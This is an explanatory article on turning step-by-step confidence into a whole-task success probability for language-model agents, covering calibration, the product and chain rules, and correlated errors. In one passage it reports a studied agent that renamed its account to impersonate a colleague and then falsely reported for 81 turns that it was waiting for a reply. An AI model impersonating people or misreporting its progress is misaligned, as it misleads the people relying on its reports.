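# Combining step-by-step uncertainty into confidence in a whole task for language-model agents

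## Steps, tasks and what a confidence number claims

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out a task through a series of actions, such as querying a database, running code or writing to a customer. The result of each action shapes the next. Most methods for estimating how much to trust a language model attach a number to a single answer. On an agent's task they produce one number per action, but the person relying on the agent usually wants a single number, the chance that the whole task comes out right. An aggregation rule is a function that turns the per-action numbers into that single number. Researchers use several such rules, which can give widely different results on the same run, partly because the numbers that go into them do not always mean the same thing.

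### The agent loop

Most agents run in a loop. The model writes a short passage of reasoning (the "thought"), takes an action, and receives an observation, such as a search result, an error message or a reply from the user. An action can be a message to the user or a call to a tool, which is a function the agent can use, such as a database query. The observation joins the text the model reads before its next thought, and the loop repeats until the agent submits an answer, the user ends the conversation or the step budget runs out.

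*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) treats this loop as a random process. The agent draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the state of the environment and the latest observation. The environment then draws the next observation from a distribution that depends on the action and the updated state. That state includes the log of everything exchanged so far, which the agent can read in full, and the system's database, which the agent sees only through its tool calls. An agent can therefore go wrong even when the text it can read looks correct.

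A step is one action together with the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the ordered record of every action and observation in one attempt at a task. Step confidence and whole-task confidence are both numbers from 0 to 1. Step confidence stands for the probability that a given step is correct, and whole-task confidence stands for the probability that the task succeeds. A monitor can compute whole-task confidence after any step.

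Whether an agent succeeded at a task depends on the state of the world, not on its transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Test suites for agents commonly run such a check at the end and record the result as 1 or 0.

Step-level confidence numbers come mainly from three sources, which *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares on tool-using agents. The first is the probability the model assigns to each token, or small unit of text, in a tool call. The second is the confidence the model states when asked. The third is how far several runs of the same task agree. Oh and colleagues point out that each source has a drawback: many leading models do not consistently expose their token probabilities,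 stated confidence lacks a theoretical basis, and repeated runs are expensive.

### Probabilities and scores

Many of these numbers are not probabilities of being correct, although they lie between 0 and 1. If a model writes a ten-token tool call and gives each token a probability of 0.95, the product of those probabilities is 0.60, while their geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.95. For a call of twenty such tokens, the product falls to 0.36 and the geometric mean stays at 0.95. These figures measure how readily the model wrote that exact string, not the chance that the call was right, and a model can give high probability to a call with the wrong date.

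An uncertainty score is higher when the agent is less sure, but it need not be a probability. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 for three actions rank them from most to least sure. Squaring the scores would leave that ranking unchanged, so you can't tell from a score of 0.9 how often an action with that score goes wrong. If a step confidence of 0.9 is a probability, however, about nine in ten such steps are correct. Scores are enough for an engineer who only wants to send the least certain runs to a human reviewer, but multiplying step confidences together makes sense only if they are probabilities.

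### Calibration and discrimination

A single case cannot refute a probability. If a tool call with a confidence of 0.9 fails, the 0.9 may still have been right, because one in ten such calls should fail. The 0.9 describes the success rate across all cases given that confidence. Scores are calibrated when the stated probability matches the observed frequency in every such group. Discrimination is how well scores rank successes above failures, and a set of scores can have either property without the other.

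Suppose an agent makes twenty tool calls, and fifteen are correct. It gives ten of the calls a confidence of 0.9, and nine of those are correct. It gives the other ten a confidence of 0.6, and six of those are correct.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. In the example both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0.

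The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Fifteen successes and five failures make 75 pairs. If the success has the higher score in 36 pairs, the scores tie in 33, and the failure has the higher score in 6, the AUROC is (36 + 16.5) / 75, or 0.70.

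Two changes to the agent's numbers separate the measures:

| Confidence on the twenty calls | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten calls, 0.6 on ten | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 on every call | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 and 0.30 (the original figures, halved) | 0.375 | 0.70 |

If 75% of an agent's calls are correct, assigning 0.75 to every call is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the bad ones. Halving the original confidence figures keeps them in the same order, so they are just as useful for finding bad calls, but anyone who read them as probabilities would badly underrate the agent.

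Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough labelled cases, an engineer can fit a curve that maps each stated confidence to the success rate observed for it. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, so it cannot reverse the order of any two scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the stated whole-task confidence of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 416 attempts at simulated household tasks. Before the repair, the calibration error over all steps of all runs was 0.650 and the AUROC was 0.293, so the model tended to be more confident on the runs that failed. Afterwards, the error was below 0.001 and the AUROC was 0.498, because the curve was almost flat at the average success rate of 0.11. The repaired estimator was the best calibrated in the comparison, but it was useless for telling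 successful runs from failed ones.

Both measures are noisy at the sample sizes common in agent research. ECE changes with the number of bins and tends to be too high when bins contain few examples. For AUROC, Bouchard and Chauhan used sets of 50 to 200 tasks, and their 95% intervals typically extended 0.10 to either side, even when the rarer class had at least twenty tasks. A gap of 0.05 between two rules on one such set means little by itself. A monitor can also report whole-task confidence at every step, so Lin and colleagues ask for calibration at each step number separately. Otherwise, confidence that is too low early in a run and too high late in it could cancel out and look like good calibration.

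### What "the step was correct" means

Measuring calibration and discrimination requires a record of which cases were correct. For whole tasks, an automatic check usually provides one. For steps, someone first has to define what counts as a correct step, and Lin and colleagues describe two definitions in use.

On the local-goal reading, a step is correct if it did its own job, such as finding the right booking or working out the right fee. On the survival reading, a step is correct if the task can still succeed after it. A step can be correct on either reading and incorrect on the other. An agent that gets a fee wrong but catches the mistake before quoting it has missed a local goal, but the task can still succeed. An agent may also read the fare rules correctly while another customer buys the last seat on the new flight, in which case the lookup met its goal but the task can no longer succeed.

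Someone can often check local correctness on the spot. For example, they can check whether the fee follows from the fare rules, and in the household simulation Lin and colleagues could label every step by machine. But the product of the local labels may not equal the task result. Let Y be the result of the task and Y₁ to Yₙ the labels of its n steps, all of them 1 or 0. The equation Y = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Yₙ holds only if one wrong step always makes the task fail and a run with no wrong steps always succeeds. Agents that retry and correct themselves break the first condition.

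Agent runs seem to succeed regularly despite containing incorrect steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Some of the runs were on *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated user. In the successful *τ²-Bench* runs, which averaged 12.6 steps, annotators marked 8.0% of steps as incorrect, or about one per run. The share in successful runs on the other three task sets ranged from 3.8% to 14.0%. Some of these labels are probably wrong, since pairs of annotators initially agreed on 89.1% of steps. The labelling rules also inflate the count a little, because steps that depend on a mistake are labelled incorrect until the agent corrects it. Even so, labelling error would have to be very large to reduce these shares to zero, as the equation requires. In failed *τ²-Bench*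 runs, 47.3% of steps were correct, which is consistent with the equation because one incorrect step makes the product zero.

By definition, the product of a run's survival labels equals the task's result, Y, even if the run is full of mistakes and repairs. This is because once a task can no longer succeed, every later label is 0, and the last step's label is the result itself. But nobody can observe these labels during the run, because they depend on what could still happen. Lin and colleagues note that estimating them is the same problem as estimating whole-task confidence.

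Researchers approximate survival labels after the fact in two ways. One is to have people read finished runs. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs, marked the failures in each, and then looked for the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. An earlier dataset had attributed one run's failure to a step that the agent got past by switching from a web-browsing tool to a file reader. The run was lost only later, when the agent made up a file path. Reading finished runs this way shows that an agent did not recover, but not that recovery was impossible.

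The alternative is to restart from the step many times and count the successes. Each restart is usually called a *rollout*. *SCAN* (2025), which studies step labels for mathematical reasoning, describes a common convention that counts a step as correct if at least one rollout from it reaches the right answer. The label then depends on the model that completes the rollouts, because a weak model may fail even from a good position.

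Work on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a worked solution, has the same split. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) judge each step by whether it is correct, but train only on the position of the first error because what counts as correct may become ambiguous after it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. This is a graded version of survival and already a whole-task confidence, so multiplying it across steps would be wrong. If the chance of success is 0.8 after each of five steps, the task has a 0.8 chance of success, whereas the product of the five figures is 0.33.

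### A flight change in five steps

A passenger asks an airline's agent for a later flight and gives a customer number, the new flight and the card to charge. Under the rules of the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* and its predecessor τ-bench, this request becomes a chain of dependent steps. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the τ-bench agent must first have the customer and reservation numbers, and it may not change flights on a basic economy ticket. The booking system does not enforce that restriction, so an agent that misreads the fare can make a forbidden change. Under the rules of *τ²-Bench*, the agent must also list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it.

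| Step | Action | Observation | Step confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the booking | The reservation and its fare class | 0.97 |
| 2 | Look up the fare rules | The conditions for changing the ticket | 0.95 |
| 3 | Work out the fee | The amount due | 0.90 |
| 4 | Get the passenger's agreement | An explicit yes | 0.98 |
| 5 | Make the change | Confirmation from the booking system | 0.95 |

The figures are invented for illustration. Each is a well-calibrated probability that the step meets its local goal. The task succeeds if the database ends up holding the right new flight at the right price, with the passenger's consent.

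Even if the five figures are perfectly calibrated, they are not enough to determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. An agent that has misread the fare rules will seldom arrive at the right fee, so it matters whether 0.90 is the success rate of step 3 across all runs or only across runs in which the lookup succeeded. The agent might also notice a wrong fee while drafting its message to the passenger, in which case the task could still succeed despite the failure at step 3. The figures also cover only the steps that the agent took. If the passenger had not named a card, the agent would have needed to ask for one, and forgetting to ask would not have lowered any of the five figures.

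What single number should follow from these five?

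## Multiplying step confidences

The simplest way to get one number from five is to multiply them. For a run of n steps with step confidences c₁ to cₙ, the product rule sets the whole-task confidence C at

C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Multiplying the step confidences for the flight change gives 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.77. If that figure is right, the agent will fail about 23 in every 100 such requests, even though no step has a confidence below 0.90. The product cannot exceed the lowest confidence in the run, and each additional step with a confidence below 1 reduces it.

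Programs usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log C = log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log cₙ

Adding the logarithms of the step confidences keeps the result from becoming too small for a computer to store, and it shows how much each step lowers the overall confidence. In natural logarithms, the five steps subtract 0.030, 0.051, 0.105, 0.020 and 0.051, about 0.26 in all, and the fee calculation accounts for two-fifths of that. When confidences are close to 1, you can also add up the steps' chances of failure. Here they total 0.25, so the chance of success is about 0.75.

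### From missile parts to tokens

Reliability engineers use the same formula for parts in series, where a machine works only if all its parts work. They call it Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1 flying bombs all failed, although their builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. Lusser analysed the missile and found that the reliability of the whole was the product of the reliabilities of its parts.

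The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the idea of multiplying reliabilities to Eric Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one part survives with probability 1/x, then n identical parts all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. In the handbook's example, a system of 400 parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, has a reliability of 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 0.018, so 982 out of 1,000 such systems should fail. According to the handbook, the formula applies when the failure of any part causes the whole system to fail and parts fail independently of one another. The handbook considers independence a safe assumption for most practical purposes, but says engineers have to use conditional probabilities where it does not hold.

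A language model assigns each token a probability that depends on the text so far, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the exact probability of the whole string. Oh and colleagues extend this to agents by multiplying the probabilities of all the actions and observations in a run, each given what came before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the uncertainty of the whole run is the uncertainty in the user's opening request plus the uncertainties of all the actions and observations.

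These products don't assume that steps are independent, because each factor is conditioned on what came before. But, like the product for a single tool call, they don't measure correctness. For example, the agent could ask the passenger for consent in a thousand equally good wordings, each with a tiny probability. Lin and colleagues similarly note that entropy, which measures how spread out the agent's choices are, may be high only because several actions would work equally well.

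Other researchers multiply probabilities of being correct. In their work on process reward models, Lightman and colleagues scored a worked solution by the product of its steps' probabilities or by the lowest of them. A well-known argument about language models applies the product to tokens. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, then a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) calculates the half-life, the length at which the chance of a flawless text falls to one half, as about 70 tokens when e is 1% and about 700 when e is 0.1%. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the argument in a 2024 interview to claim that such models "are doomed", but granted that independence was a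 strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

The algebra is sound, but researchers disagree about whether tokens fail in this way. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that correctness depends on a small number of decisive tokens. If that number grows more slowly than the text, accuracy falls more slowly than (1 − e)ⁿ, and if it stops growing, accuracy levels off. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, instead propose that in repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, which draws on earlier text, and produce a wrong token when they cross a threshold. Their formula, which has two adjustable parameters, closely matched the accuracy of three models on most of the tasks they tried.

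An average error rate can also hide how errors compound. Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per step. Perplexity does not measure the further errors that accumulate when a model continues from its own output rather than from text that people wrote.

An agent's early mistake can enter its record, and later steps then treat it as fact. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) call this the "Spiral of Hallucination" in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* and describe it with a product. In their model, the probability that a run is still free of critical errors after step t is the same probability after step t − 1, multiplied by the agent's confidence in step t. One step with a confidence near zero brings the result near zero, and no later step can raise it.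 In practice, they approximate this by multiplying the confidences that the agent states, or by taking the smallest. To test their agent, however, they scored each run by its last, lowest or average confidence, not by the product.

Some published results labeled "product" do not use the product rule. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, takes the nth root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the step confidences, and presents it as an instance of Zhang and colleagues' estimate. For the flight change, the geometric mean is 0.95 and the product is 0.77. Because the geometric mean corrects for the number of steps, it does not estimate the chance that all the steps succeeded.

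### What the rule assumes

The product of the step confidences equals the chance that the whole task succeeds if every step has to succeed, each confidence is the true probability that its step is correct, and the steps are independent.

Agents often don't need every step to succeed, as the many repaired mistakes in successful runs showed. Suppose the agent catches half of its wrong fees while drafting the message to the passenger. The fee is then right in 95% of runs instead of 90%, and the chance of success rises from 0.77 to 0.82. The product can also be wrong if the list of steps is incomplete. Suppose the list leaves out asking for the card, which the agent forgets to do in 3% of runs. Without the fee corrections, the chance of success is then 0.75, but the product is still 0.77.

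Errors in step confidences compound when they are in the same direction. An agent might state 0.95 confidence in each of five independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time. Multiplying these confidences gives 0.77, but the true chance that all five steps succeed is 0.59. Overstating each step by 5 percentage points therefore overstates confidence in the whole task by 18.

Calibration helps, but it only ensures that a stated confidence matches the average success rate over all runs given that confidence. Suppose the agent always gets the fee right on simple fares, gets it right 80% of the time on complicated ones, and sees both equally often. A confidence of 0.90 on every fee is then perfectly calibrated. But for a passenger with a complicated fare, the product of the step confidences should be 0.69, not 0.77.

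Steps are independent if learning that some succeeded would not change the chance that another did. If the complicated fares also make the fare rules harder to read, the steps are not independent, because failures at steps 2 and 3 will tend to affect the same passengers. Even without such a common cause, an agent's steps are linked because the agent works out the fee from the rules it has just read.

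### The chain rule

Independence is a stronger condition than the formula needs. For any set of steps, however closely they depend on one another, the chain rule of probability states that

P(all n steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × … × P(step n correct, given steps 1 to n − 1 correct)

Each factor after the first is a conditional success probability, the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct. A step's marginal success probability is its success rate over all runs, regardless of what happened earlier. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the exact probability that every step is correct. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives the same result if they equal the conditional ones, as they do when steps are independent, but can be wrong otherwise.

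Suppose the fare-rules lookup and the fee calculation have marginal success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. In 1,000 runs, the agent reads the rules correctly in 950, and in 893 of those it also calculates the right fee. In the other 50 runs it misreads the rules, but gets the right fee by luck in 7. The fee is therefore right in 900 runs, matching the marginal 0.90, but both steps are right in only 893. The conditional success probability of the fee calculation, given a correct reading of the rules, is 893/950, or 0.94. Multiplying this by 0.95 gives the correct joint probability of 0.893, while multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 0.855, which is too low.

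Multiplying the marginal figures gives too low an answer here because it counts some failures twice. Of the 100 runs with a wrong fee, 43 went wrong because the agent had already misread the rules. The lookup's 0.95 and the marginal 0.90 both account for those 43 failures.

The hazard of a step is the probability that it fails given that no earlier step has failed, so it equals one minus the conditional success probability. Writing λₜ for the hazard of step t, the chain rule becomes

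P(all n steps correct) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

The word comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or parts last. The table shows 1,000 flight changes, rounded to whole runs, assuming that only the lookup and the fee calculation depend on each other.

| Step | Runs with no error so far | Runs that first go wrong here | Hazard | Marginal failure rate |
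|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the booking | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2. Look up the fare rules | 970 | 48 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3. Work out the fee | 922 | 56 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 4. Get the passenger's agreement | 866 | 17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5. Make the change | 849 | 43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

That leaves 806 runs with no error, so the chance that every step is correct is 0.81. The product rule gave 0.77 because it used the marginal probability of 0.90 for the fee. Dependence between steps can also make the product too high, and the size of the error depends on how strongly the steps are linked.

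Hazards are harder to measure than marginal rates, because only runs with no earlier error provide data on them. In the table, 849 of the 1,000 runs provide data on the hazard of step 5. Lin and colleagues note that this number shrinks geometrically as runs get longer. For monitoring a run in progress, they define the hazard given everything the agent has done and observed so far, and argue that a monitor should try to estimate it. Its average over all error-free histories that reach step t is λₜ.

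An agent that trusts its record in effect assumes that the earlier steps were right, so the confidence it reports in its latest step may be close to a conditional probability. An agent that doubts an earlier step may lower its confidence in every step that relies on it, and multiplying those confidences then counts the same doubt several times. This is a risk for the agent that Zhang and colleagues built, which keeps its past confidences and the reasons for them in its memory, where they influence its next actions. Matsnev remarks that with this design the last confidence already summarises the run.

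*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* starts its derivation from the chain rule but changes two of the quantities. For each step, the chain rule needs the probability that the action is correct given that the run has been free of errors so far. Zhang and colleagues instead use the probability that the action is correct given the record, which may contain an unnoticed error. They also carry forward the estimate for the earlier steps without revising it using new observations.

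The second change matters whenever a later observation is evidence about earlier steps. After the first three steps of the flight change, the product is 0.83. Suppose that a passenger always agrees when everything so far is right, and agrees half the time when something is wrong, because some passengers spot the mistake. Once the passenger has said yes, the chance that the first three steps were right is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.17 × 0.5), or 0.91. A running product cannot rise this way, because it can only stay level or fall. Before a run starts, the chance of having made no mistake by step t can only fall as t grows. But during the run, the probability that everything has gone well so far can rise as observations come in.

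### Splitting a step

How someone divides a run into steps should not affect its chance of success. Suppose an agent works out the fee in one action and gives it a confidence of 0.9. A different version of the software logs the same work as three actions: finding the fare difference, finding the change charge and adding the two. If the agent gives each of these 0.9, the product for the fee drops to 0.9³, or 0.73, and the product for the whole flight change drops from 0.77 to 0.63.

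True conditional probabilities would not behave like this. If the whole calculation is right 90% of the time, and only when all three parts are right, the conditional probabilities of the parts must multiply to 0.9. They might be 0.96, 0.95 and 0.987, for example, or about 0.965 each. Smaller pieces of work must get higher confidences on average, so an agent that reports 0.9 for every piece, whatever its size, is giving inconsistent probabilities.

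Taking the geometric mean does not solve the problem. If each of the three parts is given 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.9, the same as for the undivided action. But if each part is given its correct confidence of 0.965, the geometric mean is 0.965, while the chance of getting the fee right is still 0.9.

Engineers can easily run this comparison as a test because they don't need to know which tasks succeeded. They can take a set of recorded runs, collect confidences once for fine steps and once for coarse ones, and multiply each set. If the two products differ by a lot, at least one set cannot consist of the conditional probabilities that the chain rule needs. Matching products don't show that the confidences are right, because wrong confidences can also be consistent. For example, an agent that reports a confidence of 1 at every step will always produce matching products.

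Multiplying token probabilities also gives the same result however an engineer groups the tokens into steps, because the product is the model's probability for the whole string. That probability does not measure whether the string is correct.

Products are also hard to compare across agents that divide a task into different steps. One agent might look up the booking and the fare rules in a single call, while another makes two calls and checks the result with a third. At a confidence of 0.95 per call, the products are 0.95 and 0.86, so the more careful agent looks worse. The extra calls might add some real risk of failure, but the check also makes a wrong answer less likely to survive, and the product doesn't account for that.

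### When multiplying is reasonable

Lin and colleagues consider the product of marginal probabilities a useful approximation for short trajectories, and for systems that make steps less dependent on each other by verifying each step independently or by limiting how much of the earlier record a step can read. Engineers devised the formula for machine parts. The closest match to those parts is a fixed sequence of a few steps, each doing one job that the final result needs, such as a program that reads the total from an invoice, converts the currency and enters the amount in an account.

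Verifying each step separately gives an engineer labels for measuring its success rate, without relying on the agent's own reports. If the program also stops as soon as a check fails, later steps run only when all earlier steps have passed. The measured success rate for the currency conversion is then already conditional on a correctly read total, so multiplying the measured rates is correct even if a misread total would have ruined the conversion. This depends on the checks catching errors, though. An error that slips through one check can still affect everything after it, and two checks that use the same model may miss the same errors.

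Under these conditions, the formula is also useful for planning before the agent has run. If five steps are equally reliable and the whole task should succeed 90% of the time, each step needs a success rate of 0.979, since 0.979⁵ is about 0.90. A team that measures 0.95 per step will succeed on only about 77% of tasks. To reach 90%, it has to improve the steps, remove some of them or add a way to recover.

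The formula changes if an agent can repeat a failed lookup. The two attempts then resemble what reliability engineers call parts in parallel, where the system fails only if every part does. With a success rate of 0.95 per attempt, a reliable check on the result and independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975. Multiplying the confidences of all the logged actions treats the failed attempt as one more step that had to succeed, so the retry lowers the calculated confidence even if it made the task succeed. An engineer can avoid this by counting the lookup and its retry as a single step and measuring how often that step succeeds. This is easy in a fixed program, where the retries are in the code, but much harder when the agent decides what to retry.

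## Correlated errors between steps

The gap between the product of the steps' marginal success probabilities and the chance that every step is correct depends on how the failures cluster. To isolate this effect, suppose an engineer knows every step's true success rate, and the task succeeds only if every step is correct.

### Two steps

For two steps with marginal success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact chance that both are correct:

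P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two results, each recorded as 1 or 0. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. A result that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

If both steps succeed 90% of the time and their correlation is 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045. Both steps are then correct in 85.5% of runs, compared with 81% from the product of their success rates. In 1,000 runs, each step fails 100 times whatever the correlation, but both fail in 55 runs when the correlation is 0.5 and in only 10 when the steps are independent. The 200 failures therefore affect 145 runs instead of 190. For the fare-rules lookup and the fee calculation in the flight change, the correlation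 is 0.58.

If the correlation is negative, the product of the step confidences is too high. Lin and colleagues illustrate both positive and negative correlation with a coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The same confidences are still perfectly calibrated, but the task never succeeds. These two cases prove their Proposition 1, that perfectly calibrated step confidences can have a product that is too low or too high.

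An agent's errors could be negatively correlated if it saves its results in one of two file formats, each of which works with one of its tools and breaks the other. This example assumes the local-goal reading, on which a step is correct if it meets its own goal. On the survival reading, the first step is never correct, because even when it meets its own goal, it makes the second step fail.

### How far off the product can be

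The step accuracies alone limit the chance that every step is correct. It cannot exceed the lowest step accuracy. It also cannot fall below one minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, because the failures spoil the most runs when no two of them share a run. For two steps, this gives the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both correct) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

With two steps at 0.9, the chance must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. The lower limit corresponds to a correlation of −0.11, so two steps this reliable cannot have a more negative correlation than that. The range widens quickly with the number of steps:

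| Steps, each with accuracy 0.95 | Lowest possible chance that all are correct | Product | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step is 95% reliable, the task's success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the failures are distributed across runs. It is 95% if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs. It is 0% if no run contains more than one failure, because the 20 failure rates of 5% add up to 100%, so every run contains exactly one.

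For short, reliable tasks, the product of the step accuracies is closer to the bottom of the possible range than to the top. In the flight change, the failure rates add up to 0.25 and the weakest step has an accuracy of 0.90, so the chance that all five steps are correct lies between 0.75 and 0.90. The product, 0.77, can therefore be too high by only about 0.02 but too low by 0.13.

Knowing the correlation between every pair of steps narrows the possible range of the whole task's success probability but does not determine it, as Lin and colleagues note. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed or fail on a separate fair coin flip, and step 3 succeeds exactly when their results match. Any two of the three steps are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero, and multiplying the three success probabilities gives 1/8. But step 3 always succeeds when steps 1 and 2 both do, so the probability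 that all three succeed is 1/4.

### Easy and hard tasks

Errors at different steps can be correlated even if nothing that happens at one step affects the next, because some tasks are harder than others. Lin and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated household tasks. It solved 96.7% of its attempts at the easiest type of task, taking 16.3 steps on average, and 13.5% at the hardest, taking 46.1 steps.

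Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a step accuracy of 99%, half are hard, with a step accuracy of 91%, and the steps within each task are independent. The average step accuracy is 95%, so multiplying it over 20 steps gives a 36% chance of getting every step right (0.95²⁰). But the agent gets every step right on 82% of easy tasks (0.99²⁰) and 15% of hard ones (0.91²⁰), or 48% of tasks overall. Over 50 steps, multiplying the average gives 8%, but the agent gets every step right on 61% of easy tasks and 0.9% of hard ones, or 31% overall.

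The table follows 1,000 runs, 500 on each kind of task.

| Steps completed | Easy tasks with no error yet | Hard tasks with no error yet | Share of error-free runs that are on easy tasks | Hazard of the next step | Chance of no error so far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 452 | 195 | 0.70 | 0.034 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 409 | 76 | 0.84 | 0.023 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
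| 50 | 303 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

A run that has gone 20 steps without an error is probably on an easy task, because most runs on hard tasks have had an error by then. The probability that the task is easy has risen from 0.50 to 0.84, so the hazard, the chance that the next step fails, has fallen from 0.050 to 0.023, even though it is constant within each task. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps misses this change because it assumes a 5% failure rate at every step.

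In the example, a correlation of only 0.034 between any two steps produces this gap, and someone checking pairs of steps could easily dismiss a correlation that small as noise. If tasks are equally long and steps within a task are independent and equally accurate, a mixture of difficulties can make the product too low but never too high, because the average of the twentieth powers is never below the twentieth power of the average. The mixture's success rate of 0.48 is still a poor guide to any one task, since the agent's chance of success is either 0.82 or 0.15.

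Mixed difficulty also makes it hard to tell from pooled results whether agents become more reliable as a task goes on. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human needs for it. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from such data in 2026 that agents' hazard rates decline during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Unless METR's fitted curve is steeper than a certain slope, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards would produce exactly the same curve, as would tasks with rising hazards.

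### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors at different steps also become correlated when an agent builds on its own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The failures in those turns were not independent, because they all followed from the earlier mistake.

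Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often one wrong step follows another in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs, nearly all software repairs or tasks in a computer terminal, using step labels that human annotators had checked. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Two language models sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

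If each step depends only on whether the previous one was correct, the software figures give a 0.97²⁰, or 0.54, chance of 20 correct steps in a row. But the average error rate rises from 3.0% at the first step to about 4.8% within a few steps, because some runs have just made an error and are more likely to make another. Multiplying the average success rates of the 20 steps gives 0.39. As with the fare rules and the fee, this product is too low because it also counts errors that follow from an earlier one.

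Errors can also follow one another because some tasks are harder than others, since a wrong step is evidence of a hard task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the error rate is 4.8% after a correct step and 8.2% after a wrong one, although no error causes another. Difficulty alone could produce Rahman and colleagues' 40.4% error rate after a wrong step only if the agent got at least 40.4% of its steps wrong on some tasks. That is possible, so their rates don't prove that errors cause further errors, but errors carrying over from one step to the next seems the more likely explanation for much of the increase.

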